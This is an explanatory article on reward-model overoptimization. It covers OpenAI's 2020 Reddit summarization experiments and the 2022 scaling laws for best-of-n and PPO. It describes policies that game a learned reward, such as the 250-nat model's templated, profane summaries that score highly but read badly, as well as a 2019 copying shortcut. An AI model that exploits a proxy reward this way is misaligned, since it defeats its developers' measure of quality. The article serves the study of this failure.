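# Reward-model overoptimization: OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiments and the 2022 scaling laws

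## What does it mean to optimize a language model against a learned reward?

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on a learned measure of quality. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two texts people would prefer. They then optimize the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. The texts improve at first, but after a certain point people like them less even as the score keeps rising. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed this at OpenAI with summaries of Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect with a simulated judge in place of people and fitted formulas to the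 results.

The two studies use mostly the same methods. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and hence to each possible output. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model being optimized. It starts as the initial policy, a model already trained on a large body of general text and then on human-written examples of the task.

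### Why a model stands in for people

Having people score every output during training is impractical because reinforcement learning needs so much feedback. Paul Christiano and colleagues wrote in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) that direct human scoring is "prohibitively expensive" and that the amount of human feedback has to fall by several orders of magnitude. In the 2020 summarization study, each main training run went through a million summaries, while the whole project collected 64,832 human comparisons, which took labelers thousands of hours. Once trained, a reward model can score new text without human involvement.

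Labelers compare outputs because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the direct predecessor of the 2020 study, reported this problem and found that, on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of the fine-tuned language model and added an output layer that produces one number, the score r(x, y) for output y to prompt x. For each pair that a labeler has judged, training reduces this loss:

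loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred output) − r(x, rejected output) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose summary A scores 1.5 and summary B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, moving them towards each other.

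The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. The policy is then trained to raise the reward model's score. This score is the proxy reward, a prediction of people's judgment learned from a limited set of outputs.

### Two ways to raise the score

Both studies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's parameters. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each output once, when it is complete. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from the text so far. PPO then raises the probability of tokens in outputs that scored above the estimate, lowers it for tokens in outputs that scored below it, and repeats the process with the updated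 policy. It keeps each update small by discouraging large departures from a recent version of the policy, but over many updates the policy can still move far from its starting point.

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the initial policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's parameters. This defines a new policy, because the selected outputs have a different distribution from the initial policy's outputs. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order has no effect.

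Reinforcement learning and best-of-n use compute at different stages. Stiennon and colleagues spent roughly 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model, which then needed only one sample per summary. Best-of-n doesn't require training the policy, but it needs n samples for every answer. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement-learning model for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web.

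### How far the policy has moved

To compare light with heavy optimization, both studies measured how much the policy had changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each output that the optimized policy writes has one probability under that policy and another under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over these outputs and measured in nats. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. At 10 nats, the typical output is about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable as it was under the initial policy.

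OpenAI also illustrates the divergence with a procedure that draws from the initial policy until an output falls in a chosen set, then keeps that output. The divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in the set, so 10 nats corresponds to a set that about one draw in 22,000 falls in.

For best-of-n the studies did not have to estimate the divergence from samples, because a formula gives it:

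KL divergence = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling can be derived by ranking the initial policy's possible outputs by proxy reward and defining u as the share that score below the selected output. For a single random draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n−1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n among the selected outputs, the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is log n − (n−1)/n.

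| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.2 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The logarithm makes best-of-n a gentle method. Going from 512 draws to 60,000 multiplies the cost by 117 and adds fewer than 5 nats.

The formula is strictly an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the true divergence can be lower. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The best of 8 draws is almost always the good one, but this only doubles its probability, from one half to nearly one. The true divergence is 0.67 nats, compared with 1.2 from the formula, and it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, for any n. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among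 the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long free-form answers but not for very short ones.

Gao and colleagues treat KL divergence as a good measure for tracking a single optimization method but a poor one for comparing methods. They point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers judged PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward to be similar in quality, even though the PPO policies had a larger KL divergence from the initial policy.

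### Penalty, budget and resulting divergence

In the 2020 study PPO did not maximize the proxy reward alone. Each summary received the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − KL coefficient × log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability of summary y for post x under the policy in training, and π₀(y|x) its probability under the initial policy. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence, so the second term charges the policy for distance. The main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. A summary that has become 1,000 times more probable has a log ratio of 6.9 and loses 0.35 points of reward.

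Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty term. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs near those the reward model was trained on, where the model's scores have some support in human judgments. In the 2019 experiments on writing style, labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper, shows that even with the penalty, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more real quality than the initial policy if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough.

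Discussions of "the KL" often confuse three things. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the initial model, and the KL coefficient sets how strongly. A KL budget limits how far the policy may move. The resulting divergence is how far the policy has moved by the end of a run, and neither the penalty nor the budget determines it in advance.

In the 2020 runs, the KL coefficient was only loosely related to the final divergence. With the same reward model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to final divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five. The two policies behind the paper's main results both had a coefficient of 0.05, but the smaller model finished at 18.0 nats and the larger at 14.0.

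In theory, the KL coefficient determines the outcome. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward multiplies each output's initial probability by e^(r / KL coefficient) and rescales the results to sum to one. At a coefficient of 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies an output's weight by e^20, or nearly 500 million. Training can stop well before it reaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a known sentiment reward and found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million sampled continuations. Longer training closed most of that gap.

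They also found that runs with the same penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. To fix this, they set a target divergence and adjusted the KL coefficient during training. A controller raised the coefficient by up to 2% per step when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. They trained one style model to 10 nats and another to 6 this way. Gao and colleagues instead set the coefficient to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement-learning experiments. Without a KL penalty, the divergence rose throughout training, so one run yielded measurements at many divergences.

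### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy, where he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. In language-model training, the measure is the proxy reward, and it becomes a target when optimization begins.

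Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. It begins when true quality peaks. Before that point, quality may rise more slowly than the proxy reward predicts, which means the reward model overestimates the gains, but further optimization still improves the outputs.

Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. Nathan Lambert distinguishes them in *Lecture 9* of his course on training with human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward on both old and new prompts, but that reward no longer matches what users want.

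Overoptimization is distinct from the inaccuracy that every reward model has to some degree. Lambert reports that John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 study, divides the errors into three kinds. Approximation error arises because the reward model cannot represent people's preferences perfectly, and estimation error because it has overfitted its limited training data. Both are present before any policy is trained. Optimization error comes from training the policy too hard against the reward model. It grows with optimization pressure, because selecting for high scores also favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

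Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly except for one flaw: it gives its highest scores to a certain kind of bad answer, which the initial policy writes once in 1,000 times. A test on random pairs of the initial policy's outputs would barely detect the flaw, since only about 0.2% of pairs would contain such an answer. Best-of-8 would return a bad answer 0.8% of the time, best-of-512 would return one 40% of the time, and best-of-60,000 would return one practically always. PPO can also end up producing bad answers practically always, because once the policy has produced one, each update makes that kind of answer more probable and the next batch contains more of them.

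## What did the 2020 summarization experiments find?

Most of Stiennon and colleagues' paper reports that a language model trained on human preferences writes better summaries than one trained only to imitate human-written examples. The overoptimization result takes up one chart, two paragraphs of discussion and a page of sample outputs. It comes from a side experiment in which they optimized policies against an early reward model well past the point where doing so improved the summaries.

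### What went wrong in 2019

OpenAI had tried summarization a year earlier, but its own researchers distrusted the result. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on 60,000 human judgments, in each of which a labeler picked the best of four candidate summaries. On Reddit posts, labelers then preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred summaries made by copying the post's first three sentences, with no learning, to the reference summaries 97% of the time and to the trained model's summaries 55% of the time.

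Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and found that 26 contained only statements the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 for a model trained on the reference summaries. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. But accuracy does not explain why they preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by using the rule of thumb "if the summary copies, then select it".

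The researchers failed to catch this in time, partly because they collected labels during training. Labels typically had to come back within about half an hour, which left little time for checking. By the time the researchers identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from their choices. On the Reddit task, labelers picked the same summary as the researchers 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the four summaries would give 25% agreement.

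The 2019 policy produced the kind of summaries its labelers chose, but their choices did not match what the researchers wanted. Overoptimization is a different failure, in which the reward model's scores diverge from the choices of the labelers it learned from. To observe this, an experimenter needs human judges whose ratings track quality, because otherwise a drop in the ratings could have other causes. Stiennon and colleagues cite the 2019 mismatch as the reason for supervising their labelers closely.

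### The task and the labelers

The experiments used Reddit posts, because people who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). From about 3 million such posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, a narrow range that limited the influence of length on people's judgments. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The policy had to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveys the post faithfully to somebody who will read only the summary. The researchers did not use news articles, a more common test, because copying the first three sentences of an article already makes a very good summary.

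OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to judge summaries, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper. It paid them by the hour however many summaries they judged, which removed one incentive to rush. New labelers went through paid training and received feedback on their choices. Before seeing the post being summarized, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The labeler then compared the two summaries and recorded a preference on a nine-point confidence scale. Each labeler also answered some questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement, discuss disagreements and dismiss the weakest performers.

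The researchers also stopped collecting labels during training. They gathered the 64,832 comparisons in large batches. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, then trained new policies against it. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended this procedure after their own difficulties.

On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 77% is not directly comparable with the 46% from 2019, because labelers were choosing between two summaries and random guessing would give 50%. It also comes from a subset of the data, and the estimated agreement over the whole training set is 73%. Agreement fell to about 65% when the least proficient labelers judged the hardest pairs, which were two outputs of the same optimized policy. Stiennon and colleagues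 attributed much of this disagreement to how difficult and subjective the comparisons were, and the researchers' disagreements with one another support that view.

The copying problem largely disappeared. Labelers now gave poor ratings to summaries that copied sentences from Reddit posts. The larger trained policy scored 46% on a measure of copying based on shared pairs of consecutive words, slightly below its supervised baseline's 49%. Better labeling doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the new policies also started from a model trained on human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, that starting point alone had reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

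### How well the method worked

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, each against a reward model of the same size. They measured quality as the share of a policy's summaries that labelers preferred to the reference summary for the same post, so 50% means the policy was as good as the references. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy reached 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size trained only to imitate the references. OpenAI reports 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

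Some of this gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies converged on the longest length allowed. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which two policies were compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. With lengths set equal, the regression put the larger policy's share at 65%, down from 70%. Length also accounted for about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. Whether this part of the gain counts as quality depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity.

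Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger policy received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the supervised baseline. It improved most in coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. The policies also wrote good summaries of news articles, though they were trained only on Reddit posts. On those articles, the larger policy nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter.

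These figures need some qualification, partly because the reference summaries, which Reddit users wrote for their own posts, are a modest standard. The people who judged the final summaries also came from the workforce that had supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had called this practice "perilous" because a policy can learn the peculiarities of its labelers. To check for this, the researchers judged some of the final comparisons themselves and agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, as often as the labelers agreed with one another. Because of the cost, they did not test whether spending the same amount of labeler time on high-quality written examples would have worked as well.

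Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) independently rebuilt the procedure in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used openly available Pythia language models of about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and trained each size with four random seeds. As in OpenAI's experiments, larger models won more often against the reference summaries. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, another language model, judged the summaries, so the replication adds no new human evidence.

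The final reward models also judged ordinary summaries well in direct tests, despite known errors such as a bias towards long summaries. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits. The smaller model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. When the researchers changed summaries to describe the wrong person doing something, by swapping people's roles, the two models scored the original higher 92.9% and 97.2% of the time.

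### Optimizing until the score stopped working

The overoptimization test addressed a practical question: how hard could the researchers optimize against a reward model before its evaluations became useless?

OpenAI trained a series of policies with PPO against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which the paper calls rm3. Each run started from the supervised baseline, and the KL coefficient varied between runs. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The resulting chart plots each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the supervised baseline.

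The chart also shows the win rate that the reward model predicted. A summary's score converts directly into an expected win rate against the reference summaries, which score 0 on average. A summary that scores 3, for example, should win about 95% of the time. The predicted and actual win rates can therefore share an axis, and the two curves would coincide if the reward model were perfect.

Lightly optimized policies wrote summaries that labelers preferred more often, as the reward model predicted. With stronger optimization, the predicted preference rate kept rising, but the actual rate levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model became, in the paper's words, "anti-correlated with human preferences".

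The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this last stage. In one sense, the relationship turns negative once the actual curve passes its peak, because policies with higher average reward are then worse. The disagreement is more serious under the heaviest optimization, where the reward model predicts an overwhelming win over the reference summaries but labelers mostly choose the references. A lightly optimized policy is better than one optimized that heavily, despite its lower score.

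According to OpenAI's post, the best samples had a predicted reward roughly equal to the 99th percentile of the human-written reference summaries. Optimizing the policy to score higher than that, a level few human-written summaries reach, made its summaries worse.

The height of the peak and its position in nats can only be estimated from the chart, because the paper gives no preference rates for these runs. Three of the policies trained against this reward model finished between 3.8 and 19.0 nats, and the appendix includes samples from a much more heavily optimized policy at 250 nats.

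The researchers set no KL budget in this test or in the runs behind the paper's main results. The two main policies finished at 18 and 14 nats, so these values were not limits that OpenAI had chosen as safe.

The smaller of these policies had moved 18 nats, almost as far as the 19.0-nat policy in the test, but it was trained against a later reward model. It won 61% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, so moving that far had clearly not ruined it. The paper reports no similar series of PPO runs against the final reward models, so it does not show whether a somewhat higher or lower KL coefficient would have produced better summaries.

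The test is limited to one task, one early reward model and a small number of policies. The paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds, although Ziegler and colleagues had named randomness between training runs as the largest source of variation in their own human evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues also fitted no curve to the points, so their result cannot predict where a different reward model would fail. The rise and fall in summary quality is better supported, because the samples from the most heavily optimized policies are so plainly bad.

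### What the summaries looked like at 250 nats

A divergence of 250 nats is very large for such short texts. Over a 48-token summary, it averages about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as probable under the trained policy as under the supervised baseline, and the policy's writing no longer resembles the baseline's. At 18 nats, a typical token is only about 1.5 times as probable, which reflects a change in how often the policy uses phrases that the baseline might well have used anyway.

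In one post that OpenAI uses as an example, a 28-year-old man in San Jose says he has always wanted to do gymnastics and asks whether he has left it too late. The normally optimized policy's summary gives his age, his wish to start gymnastics and his question, although it oddly connects the question with living in San Jose. The overoptimized policy's summary also mentions his age and gymnastics, but it says he is stubbornly putting the hobby off for logistical reasons, though he mentions none, and claims that this is harming his fitness and academic progress. It also replaces his question with a profane demand for a change of "policy".

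The paper includes eight summaries from this policy, for posts about subjects such as a broken fridge, a roommate who collects rent and a girlfriend who still talks to her ex. All eight follow the same template. Somebody is behaving badly "despite" something, usually an attempt at compromise, and the clause ends in three question marks. This behavior is "negatively effecting" some part of life, "thoght wise". Swearing follows and, in most cases, a plea for help, often with the words "pls halp". Read together, the summaries show that the policy was fitting every post into this template, but a labeler who saw only one might take it for a clumsy imitation of an angry Reddit user.

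Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of the posts. For example, a reader can tell that the landlord has not repaired the fridge. Calling the output gibberish, as people sometimes do, therefore overstates the failure. The policy kept some useful content but added a great deal that raised the score without helping a reader.

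The samples also show why the chart needed human judges. Anyone tracking only the proxy reward during training would have seen steady improvement, and these summaries had a higher average reward than the good ones. The KL divergence would have shown that the policy had changed a great deal, but not whether it had become worse.

### Selecting summaries by reward and by word overlap

A second experiment used best-of-n sampling instead of PPO. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, kept the one that scored highest on a given measure, and had labelers judge it. They did this with four measures: the two final reward models, an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about three quarters as much data, and ROUGE.

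ROUGE is a standard automatic metric that scores a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a human-written reference. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the different scales of ROUGE and the reward models do not distort the comparison.

Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries only briefly. Quality peaked at a smaller n than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower preference rate, then declined much faster. The best possible ROUGE score goes to a copy of the reference, which puts some limit on how much ROUGE can improve summaries but does not explain why they got worse. A summary can share many words with the reference and still get the story wrong, and a search through more candidates will find more summaries like this.

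ROUGE also became less informative as the policies improved. When labelers compared two summaries from a supervised baseline, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from the larger policy trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance. The larger reward model still predicted the labelers' choice on 62% of those pairs. Two labelers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on summaries from the same policy, with a standard error of 6 points, so at 14 nats the final reward model was still about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler was.

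Overoptimization also occurred with ROUGE, a fixed formula with no training data to overfit. Summary quality rose and then fell as the researchers selected more strongly for high ROUGE scores, so the problem is not limited to neural networks trained on human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues note that earlier summarization work had found the same problem with ROUGE, and that robotics researchers had seen similar behavior with learned rewards.

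Even the strongest selection in this experiment was mild compared with the PPO runs. By the best-of-n formula, 2,048 draws give a KL divergence of 6.6 nats, and reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 draws. The best-of-n results therefore cover only the low end of the KL range in which the researchers tested PPO, and they cannot show how the reward models would behave under optimization strong enough to produce the strange summaries.

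The two methods also differ in how much reward they obtain for a given distance. Stiennon and colleagues do not print the data behind their finding that the two methods gave similar quality at equal reward, although PPO had moved further. Their inventory of human comparisons does include three pairings of a best-of-n policy with a PPO policy, all optimized against rm3, and these may well be the ones they had in mind:

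| Best-of-n policy | KL divergence in nats | PPO policy, by KL coefficient | KL divergence in nats | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
| n = 64 | 3.2 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| n = 512 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

In each pair, the PPO policy's divergence was about three or four times that of the best-of-n policy. If the pairs did have equal reward, the divergence at which PPO begins to do harm is a poor guide to the safe range for best-of-n, and the horizontal axis of the overoptimization chart applies only to PPO.

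The finding suggests that, over this range, the proxy reward is a better guide to a policy's quality than its KL divergence is. This probably does not extend to policies at 250 nats, which best-of-n cannot reach in practice. With 216 comparisons, a 50% win rate also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in either direction, so one method could have been moderately better without the researchers detecting it.

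## How did the 2022 study turn the observation into a formula?

The 2020 chart showed summary quality rising and then falling, but it had too few points to fit a curve, because human labels were expensive. Estimating one policy's win rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 9,600 comparisons, so all 64,832 comparisons from the summarization project would have been enough for six policies. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how the curve changes with the reward model, so they had to measure many policies for each of many reward models, and neighboring policies often differ only slightly in quality.

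### A reward model in place of people

The researchers replaced the human judges with another reward model. OpenAI had already trained one with 6 billion parameters on human preferences for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions. The researchers treated this model's score as the true quality of an output and called it the gold reward. Because the score was easy to compute, they could measure it throughout every run.

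The rest of the experiment followed the usual procedure, with the gold model in the labelers' role:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to prompts from the InstructGPT collection, which covers many kinds of task.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They labeled 100,000 pairs this way and held out 10% for testing.
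3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 pairs. The proxies learned only which answer had won, not the gold scores.
4. They optimized the policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or with PPO and no KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward.

The researchers also trained two proxy reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out of the results. These two predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance and did not follow the trend of the others.

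The gold model is also imperfect and can score a wrong answer above the right one. In one example from the paper, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picks "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it picks a sentence about tornadoes, which has a much higher proxy reward than the sponge but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picks a sentence about potholes, which is wrong but has a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues note that single questions do not follow the clean trend of the averages.

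The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they probably share some errors, and the experiment cannot detect an error that both make. A proxy identical to the gold model would show no overoptimization, even if both were poor measures of what people want. In the paper's 2023 published version, Gao and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Leo Gao wrote on the Alignment Forum that the setup also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

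### Labels and units

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but in the synthetic labels, the answer with the higher gold score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. The researchers tried drawing the labels at random, so that either answer in a close pair could win, but the results were noisier.

Deterministic labels distort the scale of the proxy reward. Score differences should correspond to win probabilities, but if the answer with the higher gold score always wins, training pushes the proxy towards larger differences than the gold scores would imply. The researchers corrected this after the experiments by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant. They chose the constant that brought the proxy's predicted probabilities closest to those implied by the gold scores on a validation set.

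Gao and colleagues also shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average reward is 0 and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. These changes don't affect best-of-n, and they expected little effect on PPO either, because Adam, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters, is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

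Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, using both deterministic and randomly drawn labels. About a third of the random labels differed from the deterministic ones. The best gold reward they could reach still grew with the amount of training data in much the same way, although their formula fitted the random-label results slightly less closely. They studied the effect of data rather than the rise and fall of gold reward with KL divergence, but their result makes it less likely that deterministic labels produced the 2022 findings.

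### One batch of samples, one whole curve

A single PPO run gives a whole curve. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues used a method from the WebGPT project, which OpenAI also describes in its 2022 post, to estimate the result for every n up to N from one batch of N outputs. This avoided running a separate experiment for each n and repeating it many times to average out chance.

The method ranks the outputs by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, and considers every possible subset of n outputs. The output with rank j is the best in its subset if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the share of subsets in which this happens is

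weight of rank j = C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The estimate is the weighted average of the batch's gold rewards. For a batch of four outputs and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, from the lowest-ranked output to the highest. A different n requires new weights but no new samples.

### Why the formulas use the square root of the divergence

The 2022 formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a policy changes only a little, its KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d grows roughly in proportion to the change, more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues adopted this scale from earlier work at Anthropic, where reward rose roughly linearly with d. In their PPO runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time.

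There is also a mathematical reason to expect reward to rise in proportion to d at best. Aouad and colleagues assume that the gold rewards of the initial policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality from information theory then limits the gain of any optimized policy. For every positive number t,

gain ≤ KL divergence / t + t σ² / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 × KL divergence) / σ, which gives

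gain ≤ σ √(2 × KL divergence) = 1.41 σ d

The 2022 study uses units in which σ is 1, so no policy can gain more than about 1.41 standard deviations at 1 nat of KL divergence, or 4.5 at 10 nats. Best-of-n would come close to this limit if it selected by the gold reward. For example, the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a limit of 3.44 at the corresponding 5.9 nats.

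Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the limit depends on how common extreme rewards are among the initial policy's outputs. If the rewards are normally distributed, the limit rises in proportion to d.

This argument explains why d is a natural scale for the rise, but not the shape of the decline, which Gao and colleagues found by trying different formulas on their data.

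### The two laws

For best-of-n, the gold reward R follows

R = d (α − β d)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data separately for each method. They also depend on the size of the proxy and the size of its training set.

In the best-of-n law, α is the initial slope, so moving a small distance d gains about αd. The term βd reduces the gain per unit of distance, and doubling the distance doubles the reduction.

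In the reinforcement-learning law, α has a slightly different meaning. It is the gold reward at a divergence of 1 nat, since log d is 0 when d is 1. Each doubling of d lowers the gain per unit of distance by 0.69β. The reinforcement-learning curve therefore bends down more gently as d grows, while the best-of-n curve is a parabola.

### Peaks and returns to zero

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Putting this value back into the law gives a peak height of α²/(4β).

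For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). There, the law's bracketed term, α − β log d, equals β, so the height of the peak is β times the distance d.

Both curves fall back to the initial policy's level when the bracket reaches zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
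| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward back to 0 at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, as a multiple of the peak's | 4 | e², about 7.4 |

One of the paper's charts shows the predicted maximum gold scores for best-of-n, but the caption mistakenly gives their formula as α/2β, which is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The 2023 version has the same caption.

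The multiples 4 and 7.4 do not depend on the coefficients, because all curves of the same type have the same shape once they are scaled to their peaks. If x is the distance as a fraction of the peak's distance, gold reward as a fraction of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. Stopping at half the peak's KL divergence still gives 91% of the maximum gain under the first law and 95% under the second. Stopping at twice the peak's divergence gives 83% and 92%. If the laws hold, missing the peak by a factor of two loses little of the gain, and stopping too early loses less than stopping too late.

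### An example with invented coefficients

Suppose that α is 0.5 and β is 0.1 for best-of-n, values invented for this example. Gold reward peaks at d = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which requires n to be about 1,400. The gain there is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 standard deviations of gold reward.

For reinforcement learning, suppose α is 0.25 and β is again 0.1. The peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gain there is 0.1 × 4.48, or about 0.45.

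| KL divergence in nats | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.45 |

In this example, best-of-n would need 200 billion draws per prompt to lose everything it had gained. The peak comes long before that, so in practice best-of-n can overoptimize but will rarely end up below its starting point. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Its curve returns to zero at about 148 nats, and the most heavily optimized summarization policy of 2020 reached 250.

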